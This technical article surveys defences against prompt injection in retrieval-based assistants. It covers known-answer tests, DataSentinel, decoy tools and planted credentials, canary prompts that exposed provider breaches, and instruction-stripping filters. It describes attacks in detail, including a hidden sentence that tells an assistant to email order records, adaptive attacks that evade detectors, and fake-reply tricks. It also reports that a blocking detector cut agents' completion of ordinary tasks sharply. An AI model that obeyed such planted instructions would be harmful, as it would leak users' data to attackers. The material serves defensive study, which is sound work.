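Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* and explain why the phrases must be random. If an organiser instead chose an expression that people rarely write, anyone fond of it would be accused repeatedly. When the phrase is drawn at random for each paper, the chance of a coincidence depends on the size of the list, not on anyone's writing style.

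The list of possible test strings has to be long when there are many reviews, because a human reviewer could match one by chance. One of Rao and colleagues' schemes prescribed the opening words of the review, with 1,200 possible combinations, which could produce about eight false matches among 10,000 human-written reviews. Another scheme used an invented citation with 109,989 possibilities, which lowers the expected number to below 0.1. Models included the citation in 98.6% of reviews on average.

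ICML's organisers say that the chance of drawing any particular pair of phrases is below one in ten billion. A false match is more likely than that, because a long review contains many pairs. But even a review that happened to include 100 phrases from the list would have only about a 1 in 3 million chance of matching.

In trials before the deadline, most frontier models followed the ICML instruction more than 80% of the time. The highest rate Khodayari and Acharya measured for instructions found on the web was 8%. Much of the gap probably comes from what the instructions asked for, since a model could add two phrases to a review and still do what the reviewer wanted. The ICML figure is a reason not to assume that recent models ignore planted text in general. But as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the method mainly catches careless people, because a reviewer who knows about the instruction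 can easily get round it.

### The known-answer test

The firm can't use planted codes to check a live page that somebody else wrote, but the known-answer test is meant for such pages. According to *PromptLocate* (2025), a social media post briefly introduced the idea, and *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) later formally defined it.

The test needs a second language model, the detector, with no access to tools or private data. The software tells the detector to repeat a random string once and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the document. If g is the detector, k the secret string, s(k) the instruction to repeat it and x the document, the rule is

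verdict(x) = contaminated if k ∉ g(s(k) ‖ x), and clean otherwise.

Here is the test on two versions of the supplier's page.

| Step | Clean page | Page with the hidden sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the detector | Repeat HVRWQZD, ignore what follows | Repeat HVRWQZD, ignore what follows |
| Document | The seal has a two-year guarantee | The same, plus an instruction to email the order record |
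| Detector's output | HVRWQZD | The draft of an email |
| Is the string there? | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Clean | Contaminated |

The detector followed the hidden sentence, but it has no order records and can't send email, so this does no harm. A string of seven random capital letters has about 8 billion possible values, so the detector is very unlikely to print the right one by accident.

The test result applies to the whole text and doesn't identify the offending sentence, so a firm that discards the chunk in response also loses the guarantee.

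#### Good models can make bad detectors

The test depends on the detector following planted instructions, and ordinary models vary enormously in how readily they do so. Zhong and colleagues ran the test with five small open models on 5,000 contaminated texts and 5,000 clean ones. They also measured how often each model answered the planted question while doing the user's task with no defence.

| Model | Attacks detected | False alarms on clean text | Planted question obeyed in normal use |
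|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 51% | 8% | 86% |
| Dolly-7B | 92% | 81% | 72% |
| Falcon-7B | 96% | 82% | 85% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 56% | 10% | 67% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.5% | 0% | 61% |

With Dolly and Falcon, the test flagged nearly every text, perhaps because these models often failed to repeat a string even when nothing interfered. LLaMA3 almost never failed to repeat it. It printed the secret string for 99.5% of the contaminated texts, so the test passed them as clean, but in normal use it answered the planted question 61% of the time. *PromptSleuth* (2025) found the same pattern on a harder set of attacks, where the test raised no false alarms but missed every attack.

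Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, conclude that the test measures the detector's susceptibility to injection, not whether an injection is present. The LLaMA3 row suggests that even this overstates what the test measures. A model's susceptibility depends on its task, and repeating seven letters is an unusually easy task to stick to.

This also makes it risky to use the backend model as its own detector. The assumption is that if the model still prints the secret, it will ignore the planted instruction in normal use too. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models trained by StruQ and SecAlign to resist injection. Under an adaptive attack, the test missed 99% of the contaminated texts with StruQ and 95% with SecAlign. Most of the missed attacks then failed, as expected, but 4–5% succeeded. The model's score on the user's own task also fell, from 0.65 to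 0.45 with StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 with SecAlign.

### DataSentinel: training the detector to be easy to hijack

DataSentinel, a system from Liu and colleagues, keeps the rule above and changes only the detector. They fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral-7B, to print the secret string when a text is clean and to drop it when the text contains a planted instruction. Developers usually want a model to resist planted instructions, but a detector reveals more attacks the more readily it abandons the string to follow them.

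A detector trained only on known attacks might fail against new ones, so the training includes a simulated attacker that keeps adapting. This makes the training a minimax problem, in which one side minimises a score while the other maximises part of it.

Let x be a clean document and x′ a contaminated version of it. Let f be the backend model, u the user's instruction and y′ the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model produces a given output, so it is near zero when that output is almost certain and large when it is unlikely. The three losses are

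A = ℓ(k, g(s(k) ‖ x′))

B = ℓ(y′, f(u ‖ x′))

C = ℓ(k, g(s(k) ‖ x))

and the whole objective is

min over g of { average of [ max over x′ of (−A − αB) ] + β × average of C }

| Term | It is small when | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The detector prints the secret despite the planted instruction | The attacker lowers it; training the detector raises it |
| B | The backend model does what the attacker wants | The attacker lowers it; the detector has no effect on it |
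| C | The detector prints the secret after reading clean text | Training the detector lowers it |

The weights α and β set the importance of B and C, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

Suppose the detector starts with a 90% chance of printing the secret after a contaminated page and an 80% chance after a clean one. Then A is 0.11 and C is 0.22. If training changes those chances to 1% and 99%, A rises to 4.6 and C falls to 0.01. Leaving B aside, the score −A + C drops from about 0.1 to −4.6. The detector's side of the game is to lower this score.

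Without B, the simulated attacker could evade the detector by deleting the planted instruction, so the detector would be trained against attacks that do nothing. Without C, the detector could score extremely well by never printing the secret, but it would then flag every document.

#### The training loop

Solving the problem exactly is impractical, so the training alternates between the two sides. It starts from 500 tasks, each a request to summarise a short news text, and every round has three steps:

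1. Pick one task at random as the planted task. The other 499 serve as the users' tasks.
2. Hold the detector fixed. Adjust the text that joins the planted task to each document, over ten iterations, so that the detector prints the secret and the backend model obeys.
3. Hold that joining text fixed. Update the detector over 500 iterations, each with two contaminated documents and two clean ones.

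Three rounds were enough to bring error rates close to zero. Training took about three hours on one graphics card, which cost $0.90 to rent. Checking a text took 1.6 seconds, while the backend model took 15.3 seconds to do its task.

The simulated attacker has an advantage over a real one because it knows the secret string, but it is also more limited because a single joining text has to work for all 499 documents in a round. Liu and colleagues accepted this limit to save computing, since the 500 tasks form about 250,000 pairs and a separate search for each would have taken far too long.

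### How well DataSentinel worked

Liu and colleagues tested seven types of task: spotting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, detecting hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying sentiment, detecting spam and summarising. Each type served as both the user's task and the planted one, giving 49 combinations. Seven attack methods each produced 100 contaminated texts per combination. Two more methods, with fixed goals of their own, each produced 100 per user task. The total is 35,700 contaminated texts, alongside 700 clean ones.

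| Measure | Plain known-answer test | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on clean text, by user's task | 1–10% | 0–1% |
| Missed, computer-optimised attack, by planted task | 0–21% | 0–1% |
| Missed, optimised adaptive attack, planted and user's tasks differ | 18–53% | 0–6% |
| Missed, optimised adaptive attack, both tasks are sentiment | 93% | 87% |

Much of the detector's resistance to adaptive attacks seems to come from training against a simulated attacker. Liu and colleagues also trained a detector using only simple attacks, and the optimised adaptive attack got past it 16–43% of the time when the tasks differed. Making a detector easier to hijack therefore helped only a little, on its own, against an attacker who was trying to avoid it.

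The last row of the table shows a weakness that better training may not remove. If the user wants to know whether a product review is positive, an attacker who wants the answer "positive" doesn't need to plant an instruction. Extra text that sways the model's judgement is enough, and it gives the detector no competing instruction to follow. Liu and colleagues used sentiment as the planted task in all their adaptive attacks, so the 87% figure comes from one pairing of tasks, but the explanation should apply to others.

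Knowledge poisoning gets past the detector for the same reason. Even a detector that works perfectly will print the secret after reading the false ten-year guarantee, and pass the page as clean.

The detector also catches few attempts by users to steal the developer's standing instructions. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that it flagged only 38.3% of such requests. Liu and colleagues built it to examine documents, so this is more a limit of its scope than a failure.

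#### Manuals and long documents

DataSentinel's false alarm rate may not stay low on the pump firm's manuals, which are full of instructions, such as telling the reader to switch off the power before opening the housing. Liu and colleagues warn that the detector may flag harmless instructions. Their clean texts were things like text messages, film-review sentences and short news items, which gave the detector few chances to make this mistake.

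Long documents cause false alarms. Four of DataSentinel's five creators tested it again in *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), using papers, CVs, code and emails of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. On three kinds of long document, DataSentinel raised false alarms on 77%, 99% and 100% of the clean texts, and the plain test raised them on every clean text. This is likely because the secret comes at the start and the detector does not retain it to the end, although DataSentinel's training on short texts may also have contributed.

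RAG systems are partly protected here because they split documents into chunks. The firm should run the detector on each chunk separately, after first testing it on a few hundred of its own clean chunks to see how many false alarms it raises.

### How much a clean verdict is worth

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) identified a structural flaw in the known-answer test. Under the paper's adaptive attack, DataSentinel's detection rate fell as low as 1.5%. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) also reports that DataSentinel fails under adaptive attack and does worse on types of text absent from its training data.

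Suppose that one page in 100 from some source is contaminated. If the detector catches 99% of attacks and rarely raises a false alarm, a page that passes has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being contaminated. If it catches only 1.5%, the chance is 0.985 in 100, almost the same as before the test. The firm can't know which detection rate applies, because that depends on whether the attacker has prepared for this particular test.

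An alarm is more informative than a clean result, provided the firm has measured the false alarm rate on its own text. Many real attackers use crude templates, and the test takes little enough compute to be worth running to catch them. Qin and colleagues object that rejecting every contaminated text is wasteful when the backend model would have ignored the instruction anyway. That is a good reason not to refuse the customer's question outright, but the firm would still want to know that somebody has broken into its supplier's website, even if the attack failed.

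No one seems to have published a fix for the test itself. Choudhary and colleagues argue that more fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the flaw, and later work has mostly turned to other methods, such as examining the model's internal attention or the relations between sentences. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) accepts the criticism and recommends combining such detectors with controls outside the model that limit what an agent is allowed to do. For the pump firm, then, a clean verdict on the supplier's page should never be enough to let the assistant send an order record to an unfamiliar address.

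## What can decoy tools, credentials and documents reveal?

The known-answer test examines a document before the assistant acts on it. A decoy instead provides evidence through what the assistant, or a thief, does. The pump firm could give the assistant a fake tool that appears to open an administrator's console. The assistant doesn't need such a tool to answer questions about seals or warranties, so if it uses the tool, something has probably gone wrong.

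Suspicious wording is weaker evidence than contact with a decoy because so much harmless text contains it, including the firm's own manuals. In the earlier example, a filter checking 100,000 chunks a month raised about 9 true alarms and 2,000 false ones. Suppose those chunks went into 20,000 conversations, 10 of them with a planted instruction. If a decoy caught 3 of the 10, and the assistant touched it by accident once in 10,000 conversations, the decoy would raise 3 true alarms and about 2 false ones. It would miss most of the attacks, but an engineer could investigate every alarm.

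This advantage holds only if accidents are rare. If the assistant touched the decoy by accident once in 100 conversations, the 3 true alarms would come with about 200 false ones.

### How a decoy can go off by accident

| Harmless event | Contact with the decoy | Clue that it was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks what the assistant can do | The model names every tool, including the fake one | It never called the tool |
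| The order lookup fails | The model tries the fake console to finish the customer's task | The prompt contains no planted instruction |
| A backup program copies every file | It reads the decoy document | It runs on a known schedule |
| A security scanner checks every link | It opens the decoy web address | The visit comes from the scanner's own network |

The failed lookup is the hardest case, because the log shows a real call to a tool that nobody should need. The firm would still want to know about the call, but would be wrong to conclude from it that someone had poisoned a document.

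Scanners do open links in this way. In November 2026 the Chinese AI company MiniMax disclosed that its security monitor had been collecting web addresses from some customers' prompts and automatically opening some of them. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language account, reports that this included prompts sent under a setting meant to prevent routine storage. In the requests it checked, MiniMax found no sign that anything else had reached outsiders. A decoy address in one of those prompts could have triggered an alert without any theft, though the customer might still have welcomed the alert.

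Using a stolen credential is better evidence of malicious intent than reading a file or opening a link. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers that offer configuration files containing fake cloud keys. The servers record who takes a file, and a separate alert goes off if anyone tries the key. Any web crawler might download the file, but trying the key takes a further step. Even trying the key isn't conclusive, since some programs that look for exposed secrets also test whether the keys still work.

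### Decoy tools

An agent's software gives the model a list of tools it may call, with each tool's name, purpose and inputs. To register a decoy, the developer adds a fake tool to the list and connects it to code that only records the call. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, proposed this method in April and added a working detector in July, as part of an open-source package called prompt-shield. The detector comes with five fake tool names, including admin_shell and system_key_dump, which suggest powers an attacker would want.

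The detector assigns a confidence of 0.95 if a decoy's name appears as a separate word in the input text, and 1.0 if the decoy appears in the agent's record of tool calls. These are fixed scores, not measured probabilities. The paper's experiments on other detectors used an alarm threshold of 0.7, at which a mention alone would trigger an alarm.

The scores for a mention and a call seem too close together. A mention could come from a security article among the retrieved chunks, or from the model's own list of its tools if the software scans the conversation again on the next turn. To make a call, the model has to choose the tool and fill in its inputs. The pump firm would do better to log mentions and raise alarms only for calls.

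Munirathinam writes that a call to a decoy tool confirms an indirect injection "with one hundred percent precision", meaning that every such alarm is a real attack. The claim is based on the argument that the design gives harmless requests no reason to lead to these tools. No experiment measured the precision. The detector has passed 20 unit tests, which check whether the code recognises a decoy's name in the formats that different agent frameworks use. Munirathinam left the detector out of the paper's benchmarks because they consist of text, and it needs tool calls.

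Measuring the accident rate would take a lot of harmless traffic. If the firm ran 3,000 ordinary conversations and saw no decoy calls, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations with no decoy calls.

We also don't know what share of attacks a decoy tool would catch. The hidden sentence on the supplier's page is an instruction to look up an order and send an email. The assistant has real tools for both, so the attack wouldn't trigger the decoy. A decoy is more likely to catch an attacker who doesn't know which tools the assistant has and asks for any that give access to passwords or a command line.

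The default names are public, so the firm should choose its own. A fake tool for exporting all customer orders might attract more of the attacks the firm cares about. But a tool so close to the assistant's real work is also easier to call by mistake.

### Planted credentials

Many agents have passwords or access keys in the same prompt as fetched text. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) add fake credentials and search the agent's replies for them.

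A thief can easily discard a fake key that has the wrong length or an odd prefix, so Chauhan and Revankar learn the character patterns of each type of credential from real examples. They count how often each character follows another, then build a fake by drawing one character at a time in those proportions. If 30% of the Qs in real keys are followed by a 7, about 30% of the Qs in the fakes will be too.

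The table of counts could reveal something about the real keys, so they add random noise to it. The noise provides differential privacy. For any two collections C and C′ that differ by one credential, and any set S of possible tables,

P(table from C is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(table from C′ is in S)

If ε is 0.1, including a particular key can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. This protects the real keys but, as Chauhan and Revankar point out, it doesn't prove that the fakes look real. They checked that separately, with statistical tests and a small neural network that tried to tell fake keys from real ones. Adding more noise protects the real keys better but makes the fakes less lifelike.

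#### Setting the alarm threshold

An exact search for a planted key needs no threshold, but it misses a key that the model has altered. A detector that gives each reply a score can allow for alterations, and then the firm has to decide how high a score should raise an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar use split conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from harmless replies:

1. Collect n harmless replies that played no part in building the detector, and score them.
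2. Choose α, the highest acceptable false positive rate.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm when a new reply scores above it.

With 999 harmless replies and an α of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. If a new harmless reply comes from the same mix as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The top ten ranks are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

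The guarantee no longer holds if the mix changes. For example, if the pump firm launches a product whose serial numbers look like access keys, harmless replies will start to score higher and the firm will need to recalibrate. The calibration also doesn't guarantee how many attacks the detector will catch, because it uses only harmless replies.

In a small test, calibration raised the share of harmless replies below the threshold from 98.4% to 99.8%, against a target of 99%. The detector's precision and recall were perfect with or without calibration, so the scenarios were probably too easy to show how much it helps in practice.

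#### The odds of taking a fake

Suppose the model can see m real credentials and k fake ones, and the attacker gets it to leak one at random. If the detector misses a share β of leaked fakes, then

P(alarm) = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With two real keys, eight fakes and a miss rate of 1%, the probability of detecting an attacker who picks one key at random is 79%. Ten more fakes would raise it to 89%. But if the prompt describes one key as the order system's, the attacker can ask for that one, and the number of fakes makes no difference.

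The formula also supports keeping all real keys away from the model. The software that runs the tools can hold them and add them to each request. Then m is zero, and any key the model leaks is a fake. Chauhan and Revankar's prototype stores its real credentials in the tool software and puts the fakes only where the model can see them.

#### What the experiments found

Chauhan and Revankar tested the prototype on single-turn attacks from four public benchmarks, and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts.

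| Defence | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for planted credentials | 30% | 0% |
| Input filter | 60% | 15% |
| Both of these | 82% | 15% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

The planted credentials caught under a third of the attacks but never raised a false alarm, which is roughly what we would expect if the argument for decoys is right. They also tended to catch attacks that the input filter missed. Together the two caught 82% of attacks, compared with the 72% expected if they had been independent. The full prototype's best component, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations, detected 88% of attacks by itself, but a firm can't use it with a model it accesses only through another company's service.

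An attacker can also steal a key a character or so at a time. To test this, Chauhan and Revankar built 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak part of a secret. The planted credentials caught 3 of them. A second monitor, which keeps a running total of how much information the replies seem to have leaked, caught 45.

With only 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the running total's detection rate is roughly 79–96%. The true rate for real attackers could be outside that range because the same people designed the attacks and the defence. The monitor also needs at least three turns to raise an alarm, because its score can rise by at most about 4.1 bits per turn and the threshold is 10 bits. In the conversations it missed, the attack came early and the session ended before the total reached 10 bits.

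The prototype searches only written replies. Chauhan and Revankar call the inputs to tool calls a severe blind spot, and they are right to worry, because the successful attacks that Lan and colleagues studied nearly always sent the data out in a web request while the reply looked harmless. The firm could search tool calls as well, and it could plant decoy keys that raise an alarm when someone tries to log in with them, however the keys leaked.

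### Making decoys believable

That kind of alarm works only if the thief thinks the key is worth trying. Weinberg (2026) argues in *PHANTOM* that most generated decoys have the right format but lack local detail. A real key file at a payments company mentions the company's own services and databases, whereas a template might contain example.com and a generic administrator account. PHANTOM fills in the names from a profile of the organisation. At the pump firm, the fake key might be in a file that also mentions the warranty database.

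Weinberg generated 32 decoys with PHANTOM and 32 from templates, covering eight types of credential and four company profiles. On a believability scale from 0 to 1, the PHANTOM decoys averaged 0.78 and the template decoys 0.58. Both sets scored similarly on correct format (0.88 and 0.84), but the PHANTOM decoys fitted the organisation much better (0.71 and 0.40).

Weinberg's results are weak evidence that PHANTOM would fool real thieves. Weinberg reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6% to 100%, but no people took part. A program scored each decoy, adding points for the company's own names and deducting points for generic ones, and counted any decoy that scored at least 0.65 as accepted. PHANTOM inserts the company's names, so it was almost bound to do well. The scanners the decoys had to get past were also simple scoring rules. Weinberg acknowledges that a larger study with security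 professionals would be better.

Adding local detail to decoys still seems like good advice against a human thief. It probably matters less against a planted instruction, because the person who wrote the instruction can't see the decoys and has to leave the choice to the model. The detail may also make a decoy key convincing enough that the firm's own engineers try it.

### Documents that expose a copied collection

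A competitor might copy the firm's whole document collection and build its own assistant on it. *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this. The owner leaves the original documents unchanged and adds some synthetic ones whose text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. The owner then asks the suspect system about the synthetic documents and tests its answers for the pattern.

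In one common kind of watermark, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half, and the program that writes the text favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count. If g of the n words in the answers come from the favoured half, the test statistic is

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

Unmarked text of 400 words should contain about 200 favoured words. If the answers contain 240, z is 4. That would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests if each word were an independent coin flip, but real words aren't quite independent, so the true odds are somewhat different. Rewording by a model removes a random string, but this pattern can survive if enough of the favoured words remain.

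Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that the method needs few queries and that the added documents are hard to spot and don't harm a RAG system's performance. The pump firm might still worry that its assistant would tell a customer about a pump that doesn't exist. The firm could make its retriever skip the fake documents. They would still expose anyone who copied the stored files, but not an extraction attack through the assistant, because the assistant would never fetch them.

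### Fake secrets in two million prompts

Dragos's test of AI services used decoys on a much larger scale. It concerned theft at AI providers and involved no poisoned documents. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the test exposed breaches at three providers.

According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the planted cloud keys worked but opened empty accounts that logged every action. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so when someone used a key, Dragos could look up the prompt it came from, the model and the privacy setting.

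None of the three providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them. At one, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the attackers tested some of the keys within hours, and that the planted keys eventually turned up in tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's cloud service. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, a setting that stops the provider from storing prompts could not have protected those requests.

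The planted links were harder to interpret. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. An automatic scanner could have done this, but 24 days after Dragos sent one of the prompts, someone posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it was probably reading a stored copy of the prompt.

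OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such providers, describes its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models, from its list of those that don't retain data. It is now adapting Dragos's method to run the checks continuously.

Three breaches is a minimum, because a thief who copies a prompt and never tries the key sets off no alarm. The pump firm could put a different decoy key in each of its confidential repair notes. If someone used one, the firm would know which document had leaked, but not whether the cause was a planted instruction, a dishonest employee or a break-in at the company that runs its model.

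## How does a filter find instructions from the text alone?

A decoy can raise an alarm only after the assistant has read the planted sentence and acted on it. An instruction-stripping filter works earlier, on the fetched text itself. If d is a legitimate document and i an instruction that someone has planted in it, an ideal filter F would give

F(d with i inserted) = d

F(d) = d

The second line matters most of the time, because nearly all fetched text is clean. The filter also has to work without knowing whether the text contains an instruction or where it is. In the task defined in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, the defender controls how the software assembles the prompt but can't retrain the backend model.

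Suppose the supplier's chunk has three parts.

| Part of the chunk | What the filter should do |
|---|---|
| The seal has a two-year guarantee | Keep it |
| A hidden sentence tells AI assistants to email the order record to an outside address | Delete it |
| Customers should keep their receipt | Keep it |

Rejecting the whole chunk would lose the guarantee and make every false alarm more harmful. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) tested a detector that halted the agent whenever it suspected an injection. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does 97 tasks with email, banking, travel and workplace chat tools. No attacks succeeded, but the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed with no attack present fell from 69% to 7%. A filter that misfires on a clean chunk might deprive the customer of only a sentence.

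### Rules for hidden text and known phrases

Browsers don't display the supplier's planted sentence, so the firm can delete it without judging what it says. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, describes a tool for screening job applications that filters text in three steps:

1. Read the page's markup and keep only what a browser would show, dropping hidden elements, comments and metadata.
2. Delete invisible characters, and replace look-alike letters from other alphabets with the Latin letters they imitate.
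3. Search for known attack phrases and for forged role markers, which make text appear to come from the user or developer. Replace each match with a visible note that something is missing.

Step 1 removes the planted sentence and keeps the guarantee and the advice about receipts. If the intruder had made the sentence visible, only step 3 could have caught it, and only if the wording matched a known phrase.

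Barach tested the steps on 72 poisoned résumés, eight for each of nine ways of planting an instruction. Half used well-known attack phrases and half used paraphrases.

| Filter | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Known phrases only (step 3) | 61% |
| Hidden markup only (step 1) | 33% |
| All three steps | 17% |

The screening model was a simulation that obeyed any instruction it recognised, so the order of the rows means more than the percentages. The last row represents 12 résumés. These are probably the ones with paraphrased instructions that were either in plain view or disguised only by odd characters, since there were also 12 of those. Cleaning up the characters makes such an instruction readable again but doesn't remove it.

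*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) tested similar rules in RAG systems with real models, using 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts.

| Where the instruction was | No filter | Markup cleaned | Characters cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
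| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Text with invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |
| Average attack success rate | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% |

Each rule works on one kind of hiding place and has almost no effect elsewhere, so a firm needs both. When Guo and Wei used both rules and also required the model to cite a passage for every sentence, the average fell to 4.7%. About half of the remaining failures were plain commands in the visible text.

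Together, the two rules reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. Cleaning the markup added 3.1% to the response time, and cleaning the characters added less than 0.5%.

Rules can also damage legitimate text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, found that cleaning up invisible characters restored 97% of altered documents exactly. The other 3% differed because the clean-up also applied NFKC, a standard method of simplifying unusual characters, which changed some characters in the originals. NFKC turns a raised 3 into an ordinary one, so 10³ pascals in a pump manual would become 103 pascals. Replacing look-alike letters carries a similar risk. A hand-picked table of 47 pairs changed 3% of clean documents, and an alternative changed 15%. The firm should use the 47-pair table and leave out NFKC.

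It can also be hard to write a rule for where a deletion should end. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, has a rule that finds text addressing the agent about its task and deletes everything from that point to the end of the tool's output. On the supplier's chunk, this rule would keep the guarantee but delete the advice about receipts.

The pump firm should keep a record of whatever the rules delete. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a journal protocol that logs what the software removed from each manuscript and where. The protocol also has a person inspect any file whose hidden text layer doesn't match the visible page. The firm would learn from a similar log that someone had tampered with its supplier's website.

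### PromptArmor: a model quotes, and code deletes

A language model can recognise a visible instruction that matches no known phrase. In *PromptArmor* (2025), Shi, Zhu and colleagues use an ordinary model for this, which they call the guardrail model, without training it further.

1. The software gives the guardrail model the fetched text and asks whether it contains an injected prompt.
2. If the answer is yes, the model quotes the injected part.
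3. Code finds the quoted words in the original text, in the same order, and deletes the passage.

Given the supplier's chunk, the model would copy the sentence about the order record into its output, and the code would delete that sentence from the chunk, whether or not a browser displayed it.

Models often change spaces or punctuation when they quote, so the code in step 3 allows any characters between one word and the next. But if the model quoted two separate fragments as one, the code would also delete everything between them, which might include the guarantee. If the model changed a single word, the code would find no match and delete nothing.

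Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The agent ran on GPT-4.1. They used four forms of attack and counted a case as a success for the attacker if any of them worked.

| Guardrail model | Clean texts flagged | Poisoned texts missed | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
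| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 76.4% |

GPT-4.1 was easy to hijack when used as an agent, but it caught almost every injection when used as a guardrail. A model seems much better at recognising an injection when that is its only task than at ignoring one while doing something else.

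Small models are less reliable guardrails. Qwen3-0.6B flagged 63% of the clean texts. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of the poisoned ones instead. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind. GPT-3.5's problem was that it lacked a definition of "prompt injection". Adding one cut the share of attacks it missed from 60% to 16%, but raised its false positive rate from almost zero to 11%.

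Shi and colleagues report utility under attack but not clean utility. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. They found that PromptArmor reduced clean utility from 81.4% to 72.2%, a loss of about nine of the 97 tasks. They say PromptArmor sometimes deleted harmless content.

This is hard to reconcile with a false positive rate of 0.6%. At that rate, fewer than 3% of tasks that involve reading five texts would produce a false alarm. PromptArmor's code was not public, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own version. They also changed the prompt, and they were proposing a competing filter. GPT-4o's answers also vary between runs. The true loss may therefore be smaller than nine tasks, but a firm shouldn't assume it is zero.

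### Labelling each sentence

A small classifier needs less compute than a large guardrail model. Chen and colleagues tested two ways of removing instructions with small models. Both run only after a detector has flagged the whole document.

Their segmentation method splits the document into sentences s₁, …, sₖ, classifies each one, and joins those that pass:

cleaned document = all sᵢ that the classifier labels clean, in their original order

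The method would delete the second sentence of the supplier's chunk and keep the other two. If the intruder had added the order to the end of the sentence about the guarantee, the method would delete the guarantee too.

One extraction method trains a model to write out the planted instruction. Code then finds the longest run of text that the model's output shares with the document and deletes it from the document. The method is similar to PromptArmor but uses a specially trained model and a stricter match.

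Chen and colleagues trained the models on encyclopedia passages with ordinary instructions planted at the start, middle or end. They tested the models on 900 documents from a different source, with planted instructions for phishing, advertising or propaganda. In the "fake reply" attack, a made-up answer comes before the instruction to make the user's task seem finished.

| Method and attack | Removed at the start | Removed in the middle | Removed at the end |
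|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, plain instruction | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Segmentation, fake reply | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| Extraction, plain instruction | 94% | 91% | 100% |
| Extraction, fake reply | 62% | 42% | 98% |

All four rows use the same base model, Qwen2-1.5B. Segmentation works about equally well wherever the instruction appears, but how well extraction works depends heavily on the instruction's position. This is probably because an extraction model has to find both ends of the instruction, and when the instruction comes last, the end of the document marks one of them.

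Instructions also do the most damage at the end of a document. With no defence, Llama 3 8B followed a plain instruction 4% of the time when it was at the start, 6% in the middle and 47% at the end. For instructions at the end, segmentation cut the rate to 3.1% and extraction cut it to 0.1%. When the attack included a fake reply, segmentation cut the rate from 76% to 14%, and extraction cut it to 2%.

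These attack figures come from segmentation with a different classifier, DeBERTa, which was better than Qwen2-1.5B at judging whole documents but worse on single sentences. It removed only 83% of the fake-reply instructions at the end. A developer should therefore test a classifier on text units of the same size it will filter in use.

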